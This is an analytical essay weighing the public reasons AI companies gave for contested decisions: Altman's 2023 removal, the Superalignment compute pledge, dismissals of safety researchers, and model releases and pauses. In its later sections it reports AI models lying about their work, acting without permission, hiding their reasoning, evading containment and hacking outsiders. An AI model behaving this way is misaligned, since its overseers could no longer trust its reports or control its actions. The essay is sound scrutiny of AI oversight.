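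Murati had first-hand knowledge of both conversations. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to criticise OpenAI. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to explain his removal more fully. Someone inventing a story to damage Altman would probably have left that out.

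A Slack message from the time, which Sutskever described in his 2023 memos to the directors, also supports her. In it, Kwon told Murati that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Together, the testimony and the message make it very likely that Altman's statement was wrong, but they don't show that he knew this. He could have misunderstood something Kwon had said, and the obvious evidence to look for would be a message from Kwon to Altman about the model.

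Altman's reported answers at the trial were general. He said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to the Daily Journal. Tech Brew reports that his lawyers called the questioning "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". That description doesn't fit Murati's account, which was sworn testimony about a conversation she had herself. An OpenAI representative had earlier dismissed the disagreement over the review as no big deal.

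That is partly right, because the model got its review. But it got one because Murati doubted what her chief executive had told her and asked a lawyer. If she had believed him, OpenAI would have skipped a review that Microsoft was describing to a government as standard practice, and would have justified this internally by citing legal advice that nobody had given.

In a more recent dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of an AI system (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check without a lawsuit whether a document is on a website, but it is harder to determine whether its absence breaks the law.

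### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this research over the next four years. (Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips.) OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

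Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 magazine investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, much of it on the oldest hardware. That figure came from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it.

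These accounts are anonymous, but several people gave them to different reporters, and Leike supported them under his own name. When he resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but it later disputed that it had kept the better hardware for work that made money.

The accounts establish fairly well that the team was short of chips. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and offered several readings. The table shows how many chips the team would get under each reading, assuming OpenAI had secured 1,000 by July 2023.

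| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2% a year at first, with most of it in the last year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 |

Under the first reading, the team would get four times as much computing in total as under either of the others. A team with 10 to 20 of the original chips, or 1% to 2%, would fall far short under the first reading and well short under the second, but could be exactly on schedule under the third.

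The pledged and reported percentages also have different bases. The pledge covered only computing power secured "to date", while the reported 1% to 2% was a share of the company's computing power, which was growing fast. If OpenAI had grown from 1,000 chips to 3,000 since the pledge, 1% to 2% would be 30 to 60 chips, and the team might have received the 50 it was due on the second reading. Old chips do less work than new ones, so even this comparison could overstate how far OpenAI kept its pledge.

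The pledge was also to the research rather than the team, so OpenAI could have counted chips used for alignment research elsewhere in the company. It doesn't seem to have defended itself with any of these readings, although it could have answered the accusation by publishing a table of the chips used for alignment each quarter. The third reading became much harder to defend once OpenAI dissolved the team in the first year, before the large final allocation was due.

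Most people who read the announcement would have understood it as a promise of about 20%, starting soon. On that reading, OpenAI failed to keep it. It is less certain whether OpenAI ever intended to keep it. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's removal, in which Sutskever lost his influence. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. If most of them are right, OpenAI may have made the promise sincerely and then lost the executive who could enforce it.

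The 2026 investigation supports the less charitable view. It reported that when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike also described the commitment as an effective way to retain staff, much as Sutskever's 2016 email had described openness as useful for recruitment. In both cases, researchers were deciding where to work partly because of a commitment whose limits only OpenAI's leaders could know.

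The budget OpenAI's leaders had in July 2023 would show whether anyone had set the chips aside. The company reassessed its computing budget every quarter, so there should also be a record of what the team asked for, what it got and which projects received the rest.

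## Dismissals and the reasons given for them

Sutskever lost his influence at OpenAI in a fight over its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work. The board gave no examples. Some people guessed that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, and others blamed effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people worry about the dangers of AI. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back.

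### What the directors had against Altman

The fullest record from the time is a 52-page memo that Sutskever, a director, wrote for the board. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. In a deposition excerpted in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Sutskever agreed that this had been his view. He confirmed at the 2026 trial that he had written the memo, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

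Some of the memo is second-hand. Sutskever told a lawyer that Murati was his source for its claim that Altman had pitted her against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz counts Murati among the instigators of Altman's removal, but she testified that she had wanted him to stay. She may have complained about him without expecting the directors to act.

Two other former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also testified about the decision. Toner said Sutskever's approach to the board was a starting point. She said there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the court he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

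A dismissal based on a pattern of incidents is awkward to explain publicly. Suppose a director would vote to remove a chief executive after ten incidents and knows of fourteen. The incidents together decide the vote, but no single one does, because the other thirteen would be enough. If the board published only two or three examples, readers could fairly reply that nobody dismisses a chief executive over those.

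The timing of Altman's removal is also misleading about the reasons for it. Sutskever had been considering the removal for at least a year, but thought it wasn't feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Several directors then left, which explains why the board acted in November, but the reasons for wanting him gone probably predated that autumn.

Sutskever soon changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did this to keep the company from being destroyed. That reason would apply even if everything in the memo was true, so his reversal is weak evidence about the memo's accuracy.

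### A vague reason that a law firm found accurate

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale to review the old board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board's statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". It found that the decision followed from a breakdown of trust, and not from concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, its speed of development, its finances or what it had told investors, customers or partners.

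On that finding, which fits the memo and Toner's testimony, the public rationale was true but vague. The directors had lost trust in Altman's candour and said so, but the same words would have fitted a chief executive who hid a dangerous experiment, one who hid a debt, or one who told two colleagues different stories about a promotion. Employees deciding whether to support the board needed to know which kind of conduct it meant.

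The statement may also have been incomplete. WilmerHale found that the directors expected the removal to ease "internal management challenges", which the statement didn't mention. If they would have kept a chief executive who was just as evasive but got on well with his deputies, they left out a decisive reason. But much of the memo treats the dishonesty and the bad management as one problem, and the directors may have done the same.

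The finding about safety can be true even though the directors had complained that Altman misinformed them about safety processes and had learned of Microsoft's unreviewed release in India from an employee. A director who discovers that a chief executive has misreported a safety review may stop believing that person but still think the product is harmless. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI on safety, likewise argued that the removal was mostly about ordinary business issues.

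WilmerHale's conclusion supports the claim that the directors reported their reasons honestly, but it doesn't establish that they were right to remove Altman. The published summary doesn't state whether he had misled them. It states that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board acted within its broad discretion, but without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

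OpenAI released no full report, so outsiders can't learn more than this, and both sides have had to argue from a summary of a few paragraphs. There may be no written report, since the summary mentions several briefings for the committee but no such document. The committee expressed full confidence in Altman. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight "should be unacceptable". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who oversaw the review, later rejected the pair's account in *The Economist*.

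Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which gave them some reason to prefer a short summary. They also had a legitimate reason, because witnesses speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published. A list of the allegations WilmerHale examined, with its finding on each and the names removed, would have addressed that concern and shown readers whether the investigation supported the memo's claims.

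### Exit agreements and the equity clause

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, said the company asked him to sign a promise never to criticise it, which he refused to do. His statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8*, says the paperwork and OpenAI's messages made it clear that he would lose his vested equity (the stake in the company he had already earned) within 60 days if he didn't sign.

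After Vox reported on the agreements, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that earlier exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it, but said he "did not know this was happening" and should have known.

Vox then published incorporation papers for the company that holds employees' equity. The papers, which Altman had signed in April 2023, gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back.

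The signature proves that Altman approved a document containing those powers, but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many papers that lawyers have prepared. His statement is also ambiguous. "This" could mean the clause itself or the practice of using it to pressure people who were leaving, and he could have known about the clause without knowing about the practice. Ignorance of the clause is harder to believe than ignorance of the practice, because his name is on the document. An email in which a lawyer explained the provision to him would directly contradict his statement, but nobody has published one.

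Altman's public claim was about what he knew, which leaves open why OpenAI wanted the agreements. Nobody has offered much of a public rationale for threatening people's earned pay, and OpenAI withdrew the practice instead of defending it. Kokotajlo welcomed the change but noted that it came only under public pressure. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had at first said it did not intend to enforce the old promises, which is weaker than releasing people from them. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 to investigate the company's nondisclosure agreements.

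The agreements also distort the evidence about OpenAI's earlier decisions. If former employees who signed had kept silent, outsiders would have heard mainly from those who were angry or rich enough to give up the money.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in 2024. He gave his account on a podcast that June, and Mowshowitz stresses in summarizing it that it is only one side of the story.

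Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its models and methods from espionage, particularly by China. After a major security incident he sent it to the directors, and OpenAI's HR staff gave him an official warning for this. The company later investigated him. By his account, the official reason for his dismissal was that he had leaked a brainstorming document, which he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line in it about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he said reflected the team's publicly announced goal. It also accused him of being unforthcoming in the investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it didn't like.

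OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

He said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". If that is accurate, the memo was decisive, but the leak was also a real reason, because it would have led to a warning on its own. OpenAI's explanation would then be incomplete rather than false, and its statement to the *Times* would be wrong.

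Aschenbrenner also said that a team went through all his communications and that the shared document was the worst it could find. Searching enough of an employee's messages is likely to turn up a violation, just as searching enough of a company's documents is likely to turn up a damaging quotation. If someone writes 10,000 messages and 1 in 5,000 breaks some rule about information, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 86%. A violation found this way can be real and still reveal little about why the company wanted to dismiss the person. It would help to know what prompted the search, because a report of a leak would support OpenAI's account and the memo to the directors would support Aschenbrenner's.

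He had a financial reason not to speak. OpenAI dismissed him shortly before he would have become entitled to equity worth nearly $1 million, and he said the company offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers. He refused, which is decent evidence that he believes his account. The notes of the dismissal meeting would show whether he remembers it correctly, and the shared document would show whether it contained anything confidential.

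### The executive who opposed adult mode

In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT write erotica. According to the broadcaster KFGO's summary of the report, OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

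This is the disputed case with the least evidence. The public record contains an accusation, a denial and a sequence of events. The sequence suggests a motive, but most executives oppose at least one product, so a dismissal for any reason will usually follow a disagreement.

OpenAI at least gave as its reason a kind of misconduct that an investigator could confirm or rule out, which it didn't do in its statements about other dismissals. The accusation is also damaging, and the company could be sued if it were false.

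The first thing to establish is when the colleague complained. If he complained before she objected to adult mode, it is much less likely that retaliation started the case, though managers could still have treated her more harshly than they would have treated an ally. If he complained afterwards, the timing proves little, and one would need to know who encouraged the complaint, who judged it and how OpenAI handled similar complaints against other executives. OpenAI's files on the case contain private information about both employees, so the public will probably see the files only if somebody sues.

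### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's internal investigation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

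The three replied on 8 October with a public letter to OpenAI's safety committees. The next day OpenAI wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

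OpenAI has not published what any of the researchers did. The details come from the researchers themselves, in posts quoted by Forlini and NPR and in the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | What OpenAI told them, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way; the company gave no details and put nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
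| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | The executive's inbox had been opened to her for recruiting; she had asked for the access to end, and she reported an accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any; he removed sensitive details first and checked with his managers |

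All three reasons fit under "mishandling sensitive information", so the researchers' accounts are consistent with OpenAI's statement. But the phrase is vague, since it covers reasons involving an email inbox, a conversation with an evaluator and talks with other organisations about industry commitments. One of the dismissals could be justified and another not. Wang's case doesn't fit the researchers' broader complaint very well, because the reason she reports doesn't involve outside safety groups. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and said OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety.

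More specific claims came out later. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, who was then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected leaks of model designs. The researchers say they shared nothing confidential.

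Using disappearing messages looks bad and may have broken a rule. But many people who work on security use them out of habit, and a deleted message can't prove a leak. As with Google's deleted chats, both sides lost evidence, since OpenAI can't quote the messages and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves.

OpenAI had reason to worry about security that autumn. *The Information* had published details of its Astra model on 1 September, which the researchers deny leaking, and the Free Press Journal reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. OpenAI might well have punished carelessness that it would have overlooked a year earlier. In that case, its public rationale would be sincere, but the researchers would also be right that it had become stricter without telling anyone.

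OpenAI says the policies were "clear", but according to the letter, it was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on. A dated copy of the policies would let outsiders largely settle the disagreement. METR probably also has its half of the correspondence with Korbak, but it declined to comment to NPR and relies on OpenAI's goodwill for access. The House members asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal.

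OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader agreed "strongly" with the researchers' recommendations and denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Expressing agreement required little of the leader at the time. It would be more credible if OpenAI later gave METR the continuing access that Altman had promised in September, because the researchers feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to back out.

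WilmerHale faulted OpenAI's old board for removing Altman in 2023 without giving him a chance to answer its concerns. The three researchers make a similar complaint about the company he now runs. They had heard rumours that they were suspected of sharing a board-level memo, but they say OpenAI never put the accusation to them.

### What keeps outsiders from judging

Confidentiality protects the employee, the colleagues who complained and the company's secrets, but it also lets a company hide a bad reason for a dismissal. OpenAI could at least ask the three researchers for consent to release its findings with technical details removed. A refusal by either side would be only slightly informative, since people who did nothing wrong also dislike having their personnel files made public.

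Mixed motives are harder to deal with, because a true reason for a dismissal can hide unequal punishment for the same conduct. Suppose 200 employees at a company break the same document-sharing rule in one year, and 20 of them have also criticised the company's safety practices. The company dismisses 6 of those 20 (30%) but only 4 of the other 180 (about 2%).

| Employees who broke the rule | Number | Dismissed | Rate |
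|---|---|---|---|
| Had criticised safety practices | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Had not | 180 | 4 | about 2% |

The company can truthfully say that all ten people it dismissed had broken the rule. But if it had dismissed critics at the same lower rate as the other rule-breakers, it would have dismissed fewer than one of them. Something connected with being a critic accounts for most of the difference. It may be retaliation, or the critics may have shared more sensitive documents or ignored earlier warnings. Finding out would require the files of the 190 people who kept their jobs, which are seldom disclosed in a dispute over a single dismissal.

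In 2024, Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, wrote that staff could worry about AI in public as much as they liked, with "just one red line", which was sharing confidential information. Under that rule, OpenAI could consistently dismiss people for leaks and tolerate loud critics. Aschenbrenner and the three researchers accept that secrets need protecting but deny having broken the rule. Achiam's description is too general to establish what counted as confidential at a given time.

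Almost every witness has an interest in how a dismissal is explained. Dismissed employees want to restore their reputations, managers have to defend their decisions, and Sutskever and Murati now run companies that compete with OpenAI. Colleagues who stayed are often best placed to know how the rules worked in practice, but risk their jobs by speaking. When 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in June 2024 asking for the right to warn the public, all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

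## Decisions to release, change or hold back AI models

Three weeks before those employees published their letter, OpenAI had launched GPT-4o, a model that worked with speech and images as well as text. It was the first major launch under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy of testing new models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Staff ran the tests in one week.

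### One week of tests for GPT-4o

In a July 2024 *Washington Post* report, three people said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she accepted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, who also stayed anonymous, thought a week was enough for the tests, even if the timing had been "squeezed". His team had done practice runs, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI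 would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI expected to launch something in May whatever the tests found. It also means the tests could change which version OpenAI released but not the release date. Held's statement addressed whether the tests were adequate but didn't explain why they had to fit into a week.

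Whether a model has been tested enough is also a matter of degree. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, four weeks of testing would find the ability 90% of the time, and one week would find it 60% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is about 0.5% after four weeks of testing and 2% after one. The launch will probably go well in either case, so a launch without incident doesn't show that one week was enough.

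This evidence is better than most anonymous accounts because the critics and OpenAI's defenders agree on the main facts. The preparedness team member said OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", and Held promised more time in future.

Neither side told the *Post* why the date mattered so much. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had brought the launch forward to beat Google, and that Altman had overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. It had announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual conference, which fits the allegation but doesn't prove it. The complaint also included the claim about a single week of tests, but the *Post* had published that a year earlier, so the complaint shouldn't count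 as a second source for it.

Even if the Raines are right about the motive, more time for the Preparedness tests might not have helped their son, because those tests covered catastrophic risks and did not examine how months of conversation might affect a lonely teenager.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

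On 2 May OpenAI published a long explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, where sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their concern. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it now said was wrong.

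OpenAI explained its bad decision to release the update more fully than most companies would, describing the testers' advice it had rejected and the reason that outweighed it. Candour was less damaging once it had withdrawn the update, but it could still have blamed a technical fault and left out the testers.

The explanation is vague about what "liked" meant. OpenAI wrote that its trials look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but didn't publish the results. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that people who tried the update had been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had found that the update pushed too hard to keep conversations going. People return to products they like, so the two accounts are compatible. But if daily return visits counted for more than ratings, the decision was closer to Instagram's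 refusal of private accounts than OpenAI's wording suggests. The trial's scorecard would show how much each measure counted.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

The internal record on more recent decisions is much thinner. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving a preview of Claude Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, to selected organisations, about 150 of them according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It withheld the model from the public on the grounds that attackers could use its hacking skills. In June it released Fable 5, a public version with extensive safety controls, and kept Mythos itself restricted.

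Some people suspect that Anthropic restricted its AI to promote itself. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported one specialist's view that the company's dire warnings about its own AI were "pure hype", and described Anthropic as positioning itself as the only AI firm people could trust. People infer this motive from Anthropic's incentives, since nobody has published a document in which its staff planned the restriction as advertising.

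Anthropic didn't invent the danger. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) recounts how the White House shut off both models in June, and Crilly's article notes that the government lifted its export controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Officials may have relied partly on Anthropic's own warnings, but they had no stake in its marketing. Still, a true warning can also be good advertising, so the fact that the danger was real doesn't establish why Anthropic acted.

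A shortage of computing power is another possible explanation. A lab without enough chips to serve everyone would have to ration a large model anyway, and might prefer to present the rationing as caution. This is also only an inference, and the June release counts against it. Fable 5 presumably needs about as many chips as Mythos, so once Anthropic could serve Fable 5 to ordinary customers, a shortage no longer explained why it held back the version with fewer safeguards. A shortage could still explain the restriction in April.

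Barlow (2026), *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’*, raised the opposite doubt by contrasting months of warnings about Mythos with the June decision to sell a public version. The two are consistent if the safety controls work, because Anthropic had objected to releasing the model without them, but the decision looks commercially motivated if the controls don't work.

In an October reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the delay of Mythos among safety measures that had been "very costly to us commercially". He added that people could suggest ulterior motives for each one. Mowshowitz (2026), who published the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the measures had been expensive but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them hidden from the public, had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

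The revenue a company loses by delaying a release depends on how many chips it has. Suppose a lab could sell $50 million of access a month with unlimited chips, but has only enough to supply $10 million and already sells $8 million to chosen partners. Keeping the model from the public loses it $2 million a month, rather than the $42 million it would lose with unlimited chips. Amodei's claim would be much easier to judge alongside a forecast made in April of how much access Anthropic could have supplied.

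### The promise to pause

Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but the new version dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

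Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the change alongside Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its work on its own chips and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. A reader could infer from the list that commercial ambition explains all four. Stan similarly paired the weakened pledge with the company's filing to go public. Both arguments rest on timing and conduct, and no published memo or testimony supports them. Amodei replied that the computing deals and the chips were ordinary business.

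"Flexibility" is a vague reason, because dropping any promise makes a company more flexible. The argument about rivals is more specific, and by making it Anthropic admitted that competition played a part, which leaves less for a critic to uncover. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Perhaps it had hoped they would make similar promises and gave up. Or perhaps the promise was easy to keep in 2023, when a pause was a remote prospect, and became harder to keep as its models improved.

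Amodei's wider theory makes the commercial explanation hard to test. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. The theory may be correct, but it gives Anthropic a safety reason for nearly every commercial decision, because almost anything that keeps the company ahead would also serve safety. Outsiders therefore need some way to tell which decisions it would have made without that reason.

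In August, after OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic said its own commitment to scaling safely hadn't changed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Yet Anthropic had disclosed a security incident of its own only weeks earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Calvin's list also includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

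### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down or held something back four times in two months.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Delayed its Astra model | It needed stronger security | A senator had demanded information about its security the day before |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | OpenAI was rewriting its 2023 safety framework |
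| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | OpenAI was short of computing power |
| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in safety tests | A White House meeting and OpenAI's developer conference were due the next day |

The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which covers the August pause. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterwards. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

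Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, was sceptical. By September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival labs, while demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. Siddiqui reports both facts but does not show that one caused the other, so this explanation is again an inference.

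A shortage of computing power could make a pause convenient, since chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. But a company looking for an excuse to save computing power probably wouldn't add monitoring that uses a fifth more of it. The shortage also seems to have come after Astra's launch, whereas the first pause came before it.

Another possibility is that OpenAI paused to add safeguards it should already have had. In July, before the first pause, experts told Fortune (2026) they doubted that OpenAI had properly put in place the protections against misaligned models that its own framework required for large-scale internal use. Critics had made a similar claim in February about an earlier model, but OpenAI had disputed that the framework required the protections in that case. OpenAI's August statement partly supports the critics, because in it the company acknowledged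 that it hadn't monitored every run in which models used tools. On this view, safety was the real reason for the pause, but OpenAI needed it both because "models are becoming more capable" and because some protections were late.

OpenAI released Astra quickly. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the company confirmed that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability and described stronger safeguards for release. Customers were using it within about ten days. The delay had lasted a month, which was enough time for real security work but may not have cost OpenAI many sales.

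### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which would have been too vague to check without these details.

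Jain wasn't under oath, but she spoke under her own name about a decision close to her job, and test results could prove her wrong.

The timing is one reason for doubt. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and that Altman was to speak at OpenAI's developer conference on the same day. Having just held back a model would look good to a government that is considering new rules. Beaumont didn't allege that this was the motive. The timing could better explain why OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September than why it made the decision, since a company that wanted only good publicity could have given up something less valuable than its next flagship.

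An agent that lies about its work is also a bad product. A customer who asks for tested software and gets untested software with a false assurance will complain even if no one is in danger. OpenAI might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons that coincided with safety. Its stated reason would then be true, but a poor guide to what OpenAI will do with a dangerous model that customers love.

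Academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the roll-out. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached the decision, and independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

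OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it did much better on the two tests, Jain's explanation becomes more convincing. If it did about as badly, something other than the test results must have changed.

### What employees told Axios

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a description of its safeguards that gives the impression of a company with strict procedures. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Six days later, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

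| Subject | In public | What Mills's sources said |
|---|---|---|
| Containing models | OpenAI: isolated computing environments alone can't contain highly capable models | The models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests |
| Reading models' reasoning | OpenAI's chief scientist: training is designed to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions | The most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or given cover stories |
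| Pace | Anthropic's alignment lead: development is becoming too fast to keep safe | Some want to stop training new models altogether |
| Money | Anthropic: it may hold back "even when it costs us" | Staff fear that executives will choose profit over safety |

The companies had already conceded much of what the employees said about containment and pace, so someone who followed both companies closely would have found the article less surprising than its headline. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission about isolated environments, and Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

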